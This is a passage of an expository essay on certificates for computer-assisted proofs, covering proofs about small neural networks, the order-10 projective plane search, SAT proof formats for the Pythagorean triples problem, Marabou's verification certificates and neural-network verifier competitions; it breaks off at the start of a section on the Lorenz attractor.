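Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, prove lower bounds on whole-network accuracy. Their networks have one hidden layer and combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 inputs. The proof runs three times faster than checking every input and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Like Gross and colleagues, they do not account for rounding.

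Their program takes an explanation of the network as an extra input. Its bound has to be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken the bound. The explanation is therefore a certificate, like the two integers that confirm a greatest common divisor. Two earlier papers had explained these networks in different ways, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either explanation alone.

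Work on language models has so far aimed at narrower claims. In 2025 Gross described a project on a small language model and expected any complete bound to be vacuous, meaning too weak to be informative. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies a network the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2. After training, the researchers removed the network's normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads with short programs. They then verified a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The network is thousands of times larger than the Max-of-K networks, but the verification covers thousands of times fewer inputs and concerns one circuit rather than the whole network's accuracy. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) returns to local claims, such as whether the same parts of an input keep the most attention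 when the input changes slightly.

### Whether short proofs require understanding

Gross argues that nobody can find proofs of reasonable size without understanding the network. The results give this some support. The team could not shorten the part of the proof that covers the Max-of-K network's copying step, and they also could not fully explain how that step works. The failure of the earlier explanations in Wu and colleagues' study also supports the claim. Among subcubic proofs that assume a single pattern in the attention scores, the bounds are tighter for networks that fit the assumption better.

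The main quantitative evidence that better understanding gives shorter proofs is weaker than it looks. Gross and colleagues measure understanding by "unexplained dimensions", roughly the number of values a proof must compute because the explanation does not supply them. The count falls from 2^30 for brute force to 2^14 for the cubic proof and 2^12 or 2^13 for the subcubic ones. But a proof that computes fewer values will usually be shorter, so some of the correlation between understanding and proof length is built into the measure. Among the subcubic proofs in their main table, those with fewer unexplained dimensions are not consistently shorter.

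The cubic proof gave the largest reduction in computation but needed very little understanding of the network. According to Gross, its only insight is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN prove local robustness for much larger networks without explaining how they work. The argument for using the mechanism is therefore more plausible for claims about all inputs than for proofs about networks in general.

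Even for claims about all inputs, the experiments only show that one group of researchers, who started from explanations, did not find short proofs without them. An AI system might find a short proof that nobody can follow. Suppose it produced a proof for K = 20 that took 2^60 operations to check. A computer could check it, since 2^60 is tiny compared with 2^148, but no person could read it. Such a proof would refute the claim that people have to understand a network before they can prove things about it. It would not refute the weaker claim that any proof much shorter than enumeration has to exploit some regularity in the network, but that claim is close to true by definition.

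The value of such a proof would depend on its purpose. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way of grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as the latter, judging an explanation's accuracy by the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof. Gross hopes to use the same test on explanations written by AI, because a short proof with a tight bound is harder to fake than a plausible description of what a neuron does. A long, unreadable proof would score badly on this test but would still be a good guarantee if people could read the specification and trust the checker.

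However, average accuracy may not be the guarantee people want. Random sampling estimates it more closely and with less computation. For K = 20, sampling gives an estimate of 99.5%, while the cubic proof establishes a lower bound of 88.4%. A proof can cover rare inputs that sampling would miss, but a 95% bound allows failures on any 5% of inputs, including the most dangerous ones. Gross answers that these proofs already split the inputs into cases, so the same method can give more weight to dangerous cases or require that none fail, though the bounds might then be much worse.

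## The order-10 projective plane and the Pythagorean triples: proving that a search missed nothing

Anyone who doubts the brute-force accuracy figure for a Max-of-4 network can run every input again in about a minute. But some mathematical theorems rest on searches that took years of computer time and found nothing. A faulty search can also find nothing, so readers need a reason to believe the program did not skip a case that mattered.

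### The plane of order 10

A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. In a plane of order n, every line has n + 1 points, every point is on n + 1 lines, and there are n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. The plane of order 2, for example, has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Planes exist for every order that is a power of a prime, such as 7, 8 and 9. A theorem from 1949 rules out order 6 but not order 10, because 10 is a sum of two squares, 1 + 9. *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10* (Lam, Thiel and Swiercz, 1989) reported a computer search that found no plane of order 10.

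We can write a plane of order 10 as a table with 111 rows for the lines and 111 columns for the points, putting a 1 wherever a line contains a point and a 0 elsewhere. Each row has eleven 1s, and any two rows share a 1 in exactly one column. There are 2^12,321 ways to fill a table of this size with 0s and 1s, so the search needed theory to narrow it down.

The theory came from error-correcting codes. Add any selection of rows together, column by column, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The result is a codeword. Bright (2026), in *Can We Trust the Machine?*, recounts how Edward Assmus and a colleague found that the number w_k of codewords with exactly k ones would have to satisfy

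w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675.

Computer searches in the 1970s and 1980s showed that w₁₂, w₁₅ and w₁₆ are all 0. A plane of order 10 would therefore contain 24,675 codewords with nineteen 1s, so showing that it cannot contain even one would settle the problem.

Each of these codewords picks out 19 points. Six lines contain five of the points, 37 lines contain three and 68 lines contain one. Up to relabelling, there are 66 ways to arrange the points on the six five-point lines, and theoretical arguments had eliminated 21 of these starting patterns. For the other 45, the program listed every way to place the points on the 37 three-point lines, which gave 639,624 extended patterns. It then tried to fill in the remaining columns in blocks of up to six, but never completed a fifth block for any pattern. The easier cases took the equivalent of 800 days on a VAX-11/780, a common machine of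 the time, and the eight hardest took about 2,000 hours on a CRAY-1A supercomputer.

### Lam's doubts about the result

News of the result spread before the search was complete. Clement Lam's team heard on 11 November 1988 that the supercomputer run had finished. A week later they learned that the program had stopped on one extended pattern because one of its data structures was too small. They completed that case on 29 November, then found a second case like it, which they finished in January 1989.

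Lam and colleagues called their result experimental and did not consider it a proof in the traditional sense. They regarded programming errors as by far the most common mistake. They checked for these by running a slower, simpler program on selected patterns and comparing its counts with the main program's. They also predicted how many times the main program should generate each extended pattern, and checked the actual number against the prediction.

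Hardware was a separate worry because the CRAY-1A reportedly made about one undetected error per thousand hours, typically a randomly changed bit. The team therefore expected two or three errors in the run, any of which could have removed a branch of the search without anyone noticing. They found one by chance when they reran the thousand patterns processed just before a breakdown and one count changed. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam asks how anyone should receive a proof that is "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors".

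Lam argues that the search would have had many chances to find a plane if one existed. Each of the plane's 24,675 codewords would lead to an extended pattern. Even if these patterns were all the same up to relabelling, the search would miss the plane only if a random error hit that one pattern among more than 600,000. Three such errors would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting it. If the plane gave rise to several different patterns, errors would have to hit all of them.

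This is a good argument about hardware errors, but it assumes the errors are random. A programming mistake could block all 24,675 routes to the plane in the same way.

### When repeated searches disagree

Lam wanted someone to repeat the search independently. In 2011 a master's student named Roy did so with new code and also found no plane. In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2020), Bright, Cheung and colleagues replaced the specialised search code with SAT solvers, which are general-purpose programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. They found no plane either.

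But the three searches gave different counts of the extended patterns. Bright and colleagues got the same count as Lam's team for 37 of the 45 starting patterns. In seven of the other eight, Lam's count was higher, for example 662 against 168. In the eighth it was lower, 5,958 against 8,040. Missing patterns are more serious than extra ones, which may only be harmless duplicates that waste time. If the published figure is right, Lam's program missed at least 2,082 patterns in that case. The totals, 639,624 and 639,075, differ by less than 0.1%, so comparing only the totals would have made the discrepancy look trivial.

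Roy's total matches neither of the others. The SAT solver also found a partial plane with 51 columns that, according to Bright, Roy's search had supposedly ruled out. Nobody knows what caused the differences, because the code and data from both earlier searches are no longer available. The repeated searches make it more likely that no projective plane of order 10 exists, but they cannot show that any one of them was complete.

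### Pythagorean triples as a logical formula

The second theorem shows more simply how a SAT solver can provide evidence that a search was complete. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to whether the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is possible for the numbers 1 to 7824 but impossible for 1 to 7825. Anyone can check a division of the first 7824 numbers in a second, but the impossibility result needed a much longer proof.

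Their formula has a variable x_i for each number i, which is true if i goes in the first part and false if it goes in the second. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the formula includes two clauses:

- x₃ or x₄ or x₅
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅

Together they require each part to contain at least one of the three numbers. The formula for 7825 has 18,944 such clauses, and a division exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies all of them.

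Heule and colleagues simplified the formula before solving it. If a number appears in only one triple, we can place it last, in whichever part keeps that triple from falling entirely in one part, so they dropped the triple's clauses. Repeating this left 14,672 clauses. They also assumed that 2520 goes in the first part, since swapping the two parts of a valid split gives another valid split.

They then split the problem into a million subproblems, each fixing the values of 12 to 49 variables. Such a set of fixed values is called a cube. Splitting and solving took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores, and no subproblem had a solution.

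The computation also gave a partial explanation of why 7825 is the limit. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7824 with 2520 in the first part, 5180 and 5865 are also in the first part, while 625 and 7800 are in the second. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7825, so 7825 cannot go in either part. This explanation is easy to follow, but it relies on a fact about all valid divisions that nobody has proved without a computer.

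### How to check that a formula has no solution

A SAT solver can write down the clauses it derives on the way to its answer. Philipp gives an example small enough to follow by hand, with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, clause 1 requires y to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true, and we can add "x" as clause 5. Working out values from clauses with only one possibility left is called unit propagation. Since x is true, clause 3 requires y to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false. This second contradiction doesn't depend on an assumption, so the formula has no solution. The solver records this by adding the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be satisfied.

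The standard certificate format, DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology), lists the clauses the solver added and deleted. For this example it needs only "x" and the empty clause. The checker must search for the earlier clauses that lead to each contradiction, and a long certificate may have millions of clauses. The LRAT format numbers the clauses and adds hints that list the earlier clauses to use. Here "x" is clause 5 and has the hints 1 and 2, while the empty clause has the hints 5, 3 and 4. An LRAT checker follows the hints in order without searching, so it can be a much simpler program, which makes it easier to prove correct.

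Deleting a clause is safe because it can only make a formula easier to satisfy. Both formats also allow some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The assumption about 2520, for example, excludes some valid divisions, but swapping the parts of any excluded division gives one that satisfies the assumption. Since no step can make a solvable formula unsolvable, a certificate that reaches the empty clause proves that the original formula had no solution.

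### Verified checkers

The certificate for the Pythagorean triples was almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 processor hours. Checks of this kind typically used drat-trim, a fast program without a correctness proof. Philipp has since found a soundness defect in drat-trim, so it would accept some invalid certificates. This doesn't show that any published result is wrong.

Verified checkers appeared within months of the original result. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes one that its developers proved correct in Coq. They solved the problem again in 508 processor days, then spent 871 days adding hints, which increased the certificate from 175 to 389 terabytes. The verified checker took 2,608 days to confirm all million subproblems. Checking has since become much faster. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) presents an LRAT checker, verified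 in the theorem prover ACL2, that checked 68,667 added clauses in under nine seconds.

The trusted base of a verified checker usually includes the program that reads the formula from a file. A bug in that program could lead the checker to certify a different formula. Philipp's faster checker comes with a proof that covers this step too, showing that if the checker accepts, the bytes in the input file describe a formula with no solution.

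### Whether the subproblems cover everything

A million correct certificates would not settle the whole problem if one subproblem were missing from the list. When Heule and colleagues split the problem for 7824 into a million subproblems, only one had a solution. Leaving that one out would have led to the false conclusion that the numbers up to 7824 cannot be divided.

In the four-colour theorem, the proof that a list of configurations is unavoidable rules out missing cases. For a SAT problem, another certificate can do this. Suppose the subproblems are "a is true", "a is false and b is true", and "a and b are both false". Any values they leave out would have to satisfy three clauses:

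- not a
- a or not b
- a or b

No values fall outside the list, so it is complete. The same method works for a million subproblems, and the Coq-verified checker confirmed the result in 12 minutes.

Completeness is harder to establish for the order-10 plane because the search keeps only one version of each pattern up to relabelling. Bright and colleagues first used the solver to list all 3,366 starting patterns. They then added a clause excluding each one and obtained a certificate that no others exist. A separate file gives, for each pattern, a relabelling that turns it into one of the 66 that the search keeps. A checker can apply the relabellings to confirm this, without trusting the program that found them.

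For the extended patterns, they removed duplicates during the search and proved on paper that this loses nothing. They then checked the list without that theorem by generating all 56,157,420 relabelled versions, excluding each one, and proving that no other patterns remained. This took about 150 times as long, but it settles the disagreement over the counts much more convincingly than another search would. The certificates for the rest of the search took up about 110 tebibytes (121 terabytes). Checking them took 33,000 processor hours, compared with 15,000 to solve the subproblems.

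### From the formula back to the theorem

A certificate proves something about a formula, so somebody still has to show that the formula represents the mathematical problem. For the Pythagorean triples, the program that writes the formula is only 19 lines long, so a person can read it. For the order-10 plane, readers have to trust longer scripts and several theorems that nobody has formally proved, including a 1974 result about which codewords the plane must contain. Bright confirmed in August 2026 that readers still have to trust the encoding.

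Symmetry assumptions are a common source of difficulty because a wrong one can exclude the only solution. *Schur Number Five* (2017) avoids the problem by including the symmetry argument in its certificate. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019), which concerns ways of filling space with cubes, includes all of its symmetry argument except the first step, which fixes 19 values using a theorem proved on paper.

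In *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2017) closed the gap for the Pythagorean triples by defining the formulas in Coq for every upper limit n and proving that if the formula for any n has no solution, no valid division exists. They also formalised the simplification and the argument for combining the subproblems. The complete proof, described in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, involves 1,000,001 formulas without solutions, one for each subproblem and one to show that the subproblems cover every case.

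The encoding for the empty hexagon problem required much more mathematics. Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher showed in *Happy Ending* (2024) that among any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, but a formula can only have finitely many variables. Heule and Scheucher therefore left out the coordinates and encoded, for every three points, whether the path through them in order turns left or right. A proof then has to show that these turns determine whether an empty hexagon exists.

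*Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) provides this proof in the proof assistant Lean. The work took experienced Lean users about 300 hours and came to 4,700 lines. About 40% of those lines develop the theory of left and right turns, and 34% deal with the encoding and symmetry. The team also simplified the original symmetry argument and corrected a mistake in it. An LRAT checker could not have found that mistake, because it starts from the finished formula.

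### Certificates too large to keep

For the empty hexagon problem, a verified checker processed the solver's certificate while the solver was still running. This avoided storing huge files, but it left no certificate for anyone else to examine. The order-10 certificates exist but are too large to download. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file of subproblems instead of their full certificate, so that others could regenerate the rest in about 13,000 processor hours. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the link to this file was dead in August 2026.

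A sceptic will therefore usually have to run the search again, as Roy did. Roy's result, though, was only as reliable as the new search code. If a verified checker examines each step of the sceptic's search, a bug or hardware fault in the solver can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem. The sceptic can use a different solver and a different split, since the two runs don't have to agree on any counts.

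Szeider did this for the empty hexagon formula, running the solver again and feeding 174 terabytes of certificates into Lean without saving them. This produced a Lean theorem that the formula has no solution, and other Lean proofs can use that theorem. For speed, Lean runs the checker as compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom, so Lean's kernel never checks the steps. Readers who accept the theorem must therefore also trust Lean's compiler. Even with this shortcut, importing a 276-megabyte certificate took about 15 times as much processor time as checking it with the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

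## Marabou: certificates for neural network verification

The variables in a SAT certificate are true or false, but the quantities inside a neural network are real numbers. A certificate that a network has no counterexample must therefore show that a set of equations and inequalities has no solution. Marabou, a verifier whose developers include several of Reluplex's creators, can output such certificates, but the fastest verifiers do not.

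### Splitting a ReLU

A complete verifier starts by negating the property. In the two-ReLU network from the first section, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and y = a + b. To prove that y stays below 1.5, the verifier searches for an x in [−1, 1] with y ≥ 1.5. If there is none, the property holds.

Without the ReLUs, this would be a linear program, which is a set of linear equations with a lower and an upper bound on each variable. Solvers for linear programs are fast and well understood, so the verifier begins by replacing the ReLUs with simple bounds on their outputs, such as 0 ≤ a ≤ 1. The solver may then return x = 0, a = 1, b = 0.5 and y = 1.5. These values satisfy every remaining constraint, but the network can't produce them because ReLU(0) is 0, not 1.

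The verifier then splits the problem in two. Either the first ReLU is active, so that x ≥ 0 and a = x, or it is inactive, so that x ≤ 0 and a = 0. In this network the sign of x also determines the state of the other ReLU, so b = 0 in the first branch and b = −x in the second. Both branches are now linear. In a larger network many ReLUs remain undecided after one split, so the verifier keeps splitting until the linear solver has refuted every branch or found a real counterexample.

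### Multipliers that refute a branch

In the branch where x ≥ 0, the equations are

- a + b − y = 0
- x − a = 0

Multiplying each equation by 1 and adding them gives x + b − y = 0. But x is at most 1, b is 0 and y is at least 1.5, so the left-hand side is at most 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and cannot equal 0. A reader needs only the multipliers (1, 1) to refute this branch.

In the branch where x ≤ 0, the second equation becomes −x − b = 0. Adding the two equations, again with multipliers (1, 1), gives a − x − y = 0. Since a is 0 and −x is at most 1, the left-hand side is again at most −0.5.

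The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, says that this always works. Write the equations as A·V = 0, where V lists the variables and A holds their coefficients, and let l ≤ V ≤ u be the bounds. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some V within the bounds satisfies all the equations.
- Some list of multipliers w makes w·A·V negative for every V within the bounds.

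They cannot both be true, because a solution makes the left-hand side of every equation 0, so any combination of those sides is also 0. The harder half of the lemma is that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. A linear solver that finds no solution can therefore always provide multipliers that prove it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) shows how Marabou's solver can keep track of the multipliers while it runs.

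To check a certificate, the checker multiplies each coefficient in the combined equation by its variable's upper bound if the coefficient is positive and by the lower bound if it is negative. It then adds the products and tests whether the total is below 0. None of this requires division. Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so a checker can do the whole calculation without rounding.

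Rounding errors in the search then do little harm. Suppose the solver had output the multipliers 1 and 0.99 for the first branch. The combined equation would be 0.01a + 0.99x + b − y = 0, and since a and x are at most 1, the left-hand side would still be at most −0.5. Much worse multipliers might not give a negative total, in which case the check would fail and the user would lose a proof but would not accept a false one.

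### The proof tree

The branches form a tree. The original problem is at the root, each fork is a split, and each leaf holds the multipliers that refute one branch. The tree for the example has one fork and two leaves.

The checker confirms that the root matches the original problem, then walks through the tree. At each fork, it checks that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a ReLU in the network. At each leaf, it does the arithmetic above, using the bounds collected on the way down. Every number is at least 0 or at most 0, so the two branches cover every case, as the splits in the 1997 four-colour proof do.

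One step in the example needs the definition of ReLU as well as multipliers. The bound x ≥ 0 implies −x ≤ 0, and the definition of ReLU then gives b = 0. Verifiers make many deductions like this to avoid further splits. Marabou records each as a lemma, with multipliers that justify the starting bound and a label that identifies the rule applied, from a fixed list. Deductions that use only the linear equations need no lemmas. For these, Marabou stores one set of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and another for its upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound improves. Memory use therefore doesn't grow with the number of such deductions, which can reach many thousands.

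Nothing guarantees that the tree is small. Isac and colleagues point out that finding short certificates for every true property would prove NP = coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory, and may be impossible.

### Marabou's first certificates

Isac and colleagues tried the method on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had used. They tested four properties per network, and in 113 of the 180 cases Marabou reported that there was no counterexample. Producing certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking them was usually much quicker than the original search.

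The 113 trees had over 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check. Those 77 invalidated 16 of the 113 certificates, because a certificate is valid only if every leaf passes. The team passed each failed leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that avoids rounding, and it confirmed all of them in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers were therefore correct even for the leaves that failed. A user can likewise run the fast verifier first and give the few leaves with numerical problems to a slower exact solver. If that solver also outputs a proof, the proof can replace the faulty leaf.

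Marabou simplifies the problem before the search, and the certificates did not cover that step, so a bug there could lead to a valid certificate for the wrong problem. The team also switched off several bound-tightening methods for which Marabou could not yet produce proofs. The 5.7% may therefore understate how much slower Marabou runs with certificates than at full speed.

### A checker proved correct

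The checker in these experiments was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so users had to trust both its code and its rounding. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a verified one in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra computes with exact numbers, and because it is both a programming language and a theorem prover, the team could write the checker, run it and prove it correct in the same system.

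Their theorem says that if the checker accepts a tree, the problem at the root has no solution. For the leaves, the proof needs only the easy half of the Farkas lemma. The harder half ensures that true claims have certificates, which isn't needed to rule out certificates for false ones. For the forks, the team proved that any solution to the problem at a fork also solves the problem in one of its branches. This single proof establishes coverage for every tree the checker accepts. An earlier version of the work, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), certified the leaf check but only parts of the coverage argument.

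This made checking slower. The team tested two sets of small networks, one with 137 ReLUs for predicting collisions between vehicles and one with 32 ReLUs for steering a robot. They used only the certificates smaller than 5 megabytes, 456 of 506, and both checkers accepted all of them.

| Average time per problem | Vehicles | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's search | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
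| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker took more than four times as long as the search it was checking, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this to exact arithmetic and their use of simple lists, which suit proofs better than fast computation. Better data structures could probably eliminate much of the slowdown, since most entries in these matrices are zero.

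The theorem starts from equations and bounds, so users still have to trust the software that turns a network and its specification into them, as well as Imandra itself. The ReLU lemmas are a bigger gap. Desmartin and colleagues wrote code to check these lemmas but had not proved the code correct, and they ran Marabou with the lemmas switched off. Marabou can work without them, but they say the lemmas are key to handling larger problems.

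### Making the certificates smaller

Marabou stores lemmas as it finds them, before it can determine which ones the proof will need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unnecessary ones. Once Marabou refutes a leaf, the method finds the bounds used in the refutation, the lemmas that supplied those bounds, the earlier lemmas those relied on, and so on. Marabou can then delete the other lemmas.

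A further step uses the slack in each refutation to remove lemmas. In the branch x ≥ 0, the total was −0.5, so the method can remove any lemmas that together lower the total by less than 0.5. The lemma b = 0 has to stay because without it, b could be as large as 1 and the total would rise to 0.5. The method removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first, so that it removes as many as possible from each refutation.

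Across six sets of problems, the team's recommended version made certificates 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%. It added 7–20% to verification time on five of the sets and slightly reduced it on the sixth. The memory saving probably matters most. With 16 gigabytes, the original method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems and proved 82 properties. Tracing dependencies without the slack step eliminated these memory failures and raised the number of properties proved to 107. For a set of image classifiers with 1,750 ReLUs, checking originally took 1,633 seconds on average, longer than the 1,278 seconds for verification. The recommended version cut the average checking time to 365 seconds.

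The verified Imandra checker can't yet check the minimised certificates because they still contain ReLU lemmas, so the team used Marabou's own C++ program instead. Isac and colleagues plan to extend the Imandra checker to cover these lemmas.

Another way to keep certificates manageable is to prove the property for a smaller network. A verifier can merge neurons to build an abstract network whose outputs bound those of the original. The certificate must then show that the abstract network has the property and that the bounds hold. Without the second part, the proof would cover only the abstract network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes certificates for this kind of argument.

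Certificates may also speed up the search. The multipliers at a leaf show which constraints caused the contradiction, so a verifier can skip other branches that contain the same constraints. Much of SAT solvers' speed comes from learning from contradictions in this way, and *PICID* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks.

### Certificates for other verifiers

The developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 verification competition, have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. Many verifiers split ReLUs, so they could in principle share a format that records only the splits and leaves the checker to refute each leaf. Such certificates would be short and easy to produce, but the checker would need a linear solver, which is much harder to prove correct than a program that multiplies and adds. A logical formula can exactly describe a binarized network, whose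 weights and signals are all +1 or −1, so SAT certificates can cover these networks without linear solvers or multipliers.

A more basic limit is that Marabou's certificates handle only functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU and max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. Functions such as sigmoid and softmax are curved, so splitting never makes the problem linear. Verifiers enclose them between approximate bounds instead, and Desmartin and colleagues note that Marabou doesn't produce proofs for those. This excludes standard transformers, which use softmax in every attention layer.

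### Testing verifiers without certificates

Before certificates, researchers mostly relied on comparing verifiers in the annual VNN-COMP competition. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this failed in 2023 on a set of vision transformer problems. Marabou reported that it had proved every property, and no competitor found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

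Zhou and colleagues built networks with planted counterexamples by training each network to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly. They kept the planted errors small, because standard attacks found larger ones more easily, and discarded any that a stronger attack still found. A verifier that claims to have proved robustness around a planted counterexample must be wrong. They also mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false.

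The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. Huan Zhang, a co-author of the paper, also leads the α,β-CROWN team. The benchmark complements the networks of Troxell and colleagues, which are robust by construction, so any counterexample a verifier reports for them must be false.

The competition has since grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and there were thirteen tools in 2026. The competition has also added planted counterexamples, and it includes 100 problems made from logical formulas whose answers the organisers know. However, the 2026 rules don't require certificates, and the organisers don't yet use known answers for scoring. Ladner and colleagues say only that they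 will explore doing so.

One competition entry, SobolBox, shows how weak the remaining check is. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and declares a property proved if those values satisfy it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox returned 204 of them on the main set of problems, yet the competition recorded only two incorrect results against it. The other verdicts may all be correct, but no one could tell from the scores alone that an unsound method produced them.

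### The distance between fast and certified verifiers

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems in 2026. Second place, with 3,108, went to Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Certificates would be especially useful for a program like this, because users would not have to read or trust code that an AI wrote. Marabou did not enter.

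The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and solving the single-pixel versions establishes very little about the network's behaviour as a whole. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their designers limited them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. By comparison, the largest networks in the minimisation experiments had 1,750 ReLUs, even though Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the certificate-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. The verified checker's largest network had 137 ReLUs.

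The leading tools are fast because they avoid most splits and run on graphics processors (GPUs). They enclose every ReLU between straight lines and pass the resulting bounds through the network, instead of solving a linear program for each branch. In the running example, for x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1, which proves the claim without any splits.

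The lines could serve as a certificate. Since the graph of ReLU never bends downwards, a line that is on or above it at both ends of an interval is on or above it throughout, so a checker would only need to test the ends. In a deep network, though, each interval depends on lines chosen in earlier layers. The checker would have to confirm all the lines layer by layer, for perhaps millions of neurons, without the rounding that makes GPUs fast. Isac and colleagues list support for such methods as future work and expect it to be harder than their work so far.

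## The Lorenz attractor: a theorem from interval arithmetic

Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists deals with quantities that vary continuously, unlike the four-colour, order-10 and Pythagorean-triples proofs. The computer rounds nearly every result, and the Lorenz system magnifies small errors.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz introduced the equations in 1963 as a crude model of the atmosphere:

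- x′ = σ(y − x)
- y′ = ρx − y − xz
- z′ = xy − βz

The Lorenz equations give the rates at which x, y and z change, and the classical parameter values are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. In simulations, almost every trajectory soon approaches the same butterfly-shaped set, then circles its two wings in an irregular order. Trajectories that start close together can end up on opposite wings.

For decades, nobody could prove this from the equations. Mathematicians instead studied a simplified "geometric model", which John Guckenheimer introduced in the 1970s and which has the main features of the simulations by definition. In 1998 Stephen Smale published a list of problems for the next century. The fourteenth was to determine whether Lorenz's own equations behave like the geometric model. In 1999 Tucker announced a proof that they do, and he published the full version in 2002.

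### Why a plot is not enough

Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved that the Lorenz equations with the classical parameters have a robust strange attractor. An attractor is a set that draws in every trajectory starting near enough to it and contains a trajectory that passes arbitrarily close to every point in the set. It is strange if almost all pairs of trajectories eventually separate by some fixed distance, however close they start. It is robust if it survives small changes to the coefficients.

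Plotting a computed trajectory proves none of this. Rounding errors grow until the plotted path has nothing to do with the true path from the same starting point, and using more digits only delays this. Even an exact trajectory would cover one starting point for a limited time, while the theorem is about almost all starting points and all later times. The difference matters because, for some smaller values of ρ, trajectories can wander chaotically for a long time before settling at a fixed point, and a plot that stopped too early would look much like a plot of the attractor. The same limitation applies to *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014), which describes a trajectory computed up to time 1000 and confirmed with 800-digit arithmetic, and presents such results as a perfect answer to Smale's problem.

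Earlier computer-assisted proofs had shown that the equations have some chaotic trajectories. However, those trajectories belong to sets that do not attract nearby trajectories, so a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of lying on one.

### Following every trajectory for one loop

Tucker avoided long simulations by using a return map. Trajectories near the attractor repeatedly pass down through the plane z = 27, and the return map takes each crossing point to the next one. If every point in some region of the plane returns to that region, then every later return is also in the region, so the computer only has to follow each trajectory for one loop.

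The program found such a region by starting with a single square, 1/128 wide, on a grid. It computed a set of rectangles guaranteed to contain all the returns from that square, added every grid square they touched, and repeated the process for the new squares. It stopped at 7,260 squares, when the rectangles touched no new ones. The equations are symmetric, so the mirror image of these squares forms the other half of the region.

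To follow a square, the program has to allow for errors from both its time steps and rounding. The textbook Euler method assumes that the velocity stays constant during a step. For the equation x′ = x with x = 1 and a step of 0.1, it gives 1.1, but the true answer is about 1.105. Tucker's version uses a range of velocities instead. If x stays between 1 and 1.2 during the step, its velocity is also between 1 and 1.2, so x ends between 1.1 and 1.12. The assumption is safe because, at a speed of at most 1.2, x would need more than 0.16 units of time to reach 1.2, and the step lasts only 0.1. Outward rounding then widens the range enough to cover rounding errors.

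### The wrapping effect

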